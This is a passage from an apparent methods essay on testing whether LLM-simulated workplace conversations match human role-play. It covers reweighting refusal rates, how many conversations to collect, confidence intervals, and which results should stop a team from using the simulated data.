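Weighting simulated dialogues can correct how often a behaviour occurs, but it does not make the examples more varied. If simulated managers refuse in 50 of 1,000 conversations and real ones refuse 30% of the time, a developer can correct the rate by counting each refusal about eight times in training. The model still trains on only 50 different refusals, and if they are all apologetic, it will learn to predict an apology whenever a manager refuses.

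### A test for a team without recordings

A team without a corpus can still collect enough conversations for a test. If the team wants to advise employees on talking to their managers, the numbers below are a reasonable starting point, though not an established standard.

1. **Look at the endings first.** Run each scene at least 15 times. If nearly all runs end the same way, the simulation fails Andric's plausibility screen, and the team should change it before paying any participants.
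2. **Recruit pairs of people for 25 scenes, with four pairs for each.** The scenes should include easy and hard requests. Each person gets exactly the information that the agent in that role gets. Those who play managers should have managed someone. At 15 minutes per conversation, the 100 conversations take 50 hours of participants' time.
3. **Collect about 30 more conversations for improving the simulator.** The team can use these to rewrite prompts or choose between models, but must keep the first 100 for the test.
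4. **Ask the participants afterwards** how the conversation ended, whether anything offended them, and whether they would have said the same at work. A few recordings of real meetings, made with everyone's permission, would show whether the role-play itself is too polite.
5. **Simulate the same scenes 20 times each** and compare the 500 results with the human ones.

The most important comparison is the share of conversations with each ending. Timing comes next, such as the turn in which someone first refuses, gives way or reveals something private. The team should also compare reactions, which the customer-service study measured only loosely. To do this, two people mark every unreasonable demand, rude remark or misunderstanding and note what the other speaker does next. Turn length and the share of very short turns are easy to count. For each measure, the team should also compare two random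 halves of the human conversations, because a difference between simulated and real speakers means little if the two halves differ as much.

A hundred conversations are enough to detect only large errors. If human managers agree in 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 30% to 50%, and probably wider because four conversations share each scene. That is enough to reject a simulation in which managers agree 95% of the time, but not to choose between simulations with agreement rates of 40% and 45%.

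Simulated transcripts can read well and still be unsuitable, so the team should decide in advance which results will stop it from using the data. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain those results away.

 

Three results seem serious enough:

- The simulated rate of an ending on which the advice depends lies outside the human interval, and the difference would change the advice. The team should then not use the dialogues to tell anyone how likely a request is to succeed.
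- People react in some way in at least 10 of the 100 conversations, for example by changing the subject after a rude remark, and the simulated speakers almost never do. The dialogues are then unsuitable for advice about such moments.
- A model trained with the simulated dialogues does no better on the human conversations than one trained without them. In that case there is no reason to use them at all.

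A simulator should not be judged a failure because a classifier can tell its conversations from real ones. Every simulator that Mehri and colleagues tested would fail by that standard, and Gung and colleagues' invented service calls were useful even though experts could recognise them. Dialogues with the wrong rate of refusals may still teach a model what a refusal sounds like.

The team will have to repeat the simulated half of the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. It can reuse the same human conversations as long as it has not adjusted the simulator to match them. The simulation card is a good place to record both sets of rates and the number of people they are based on.
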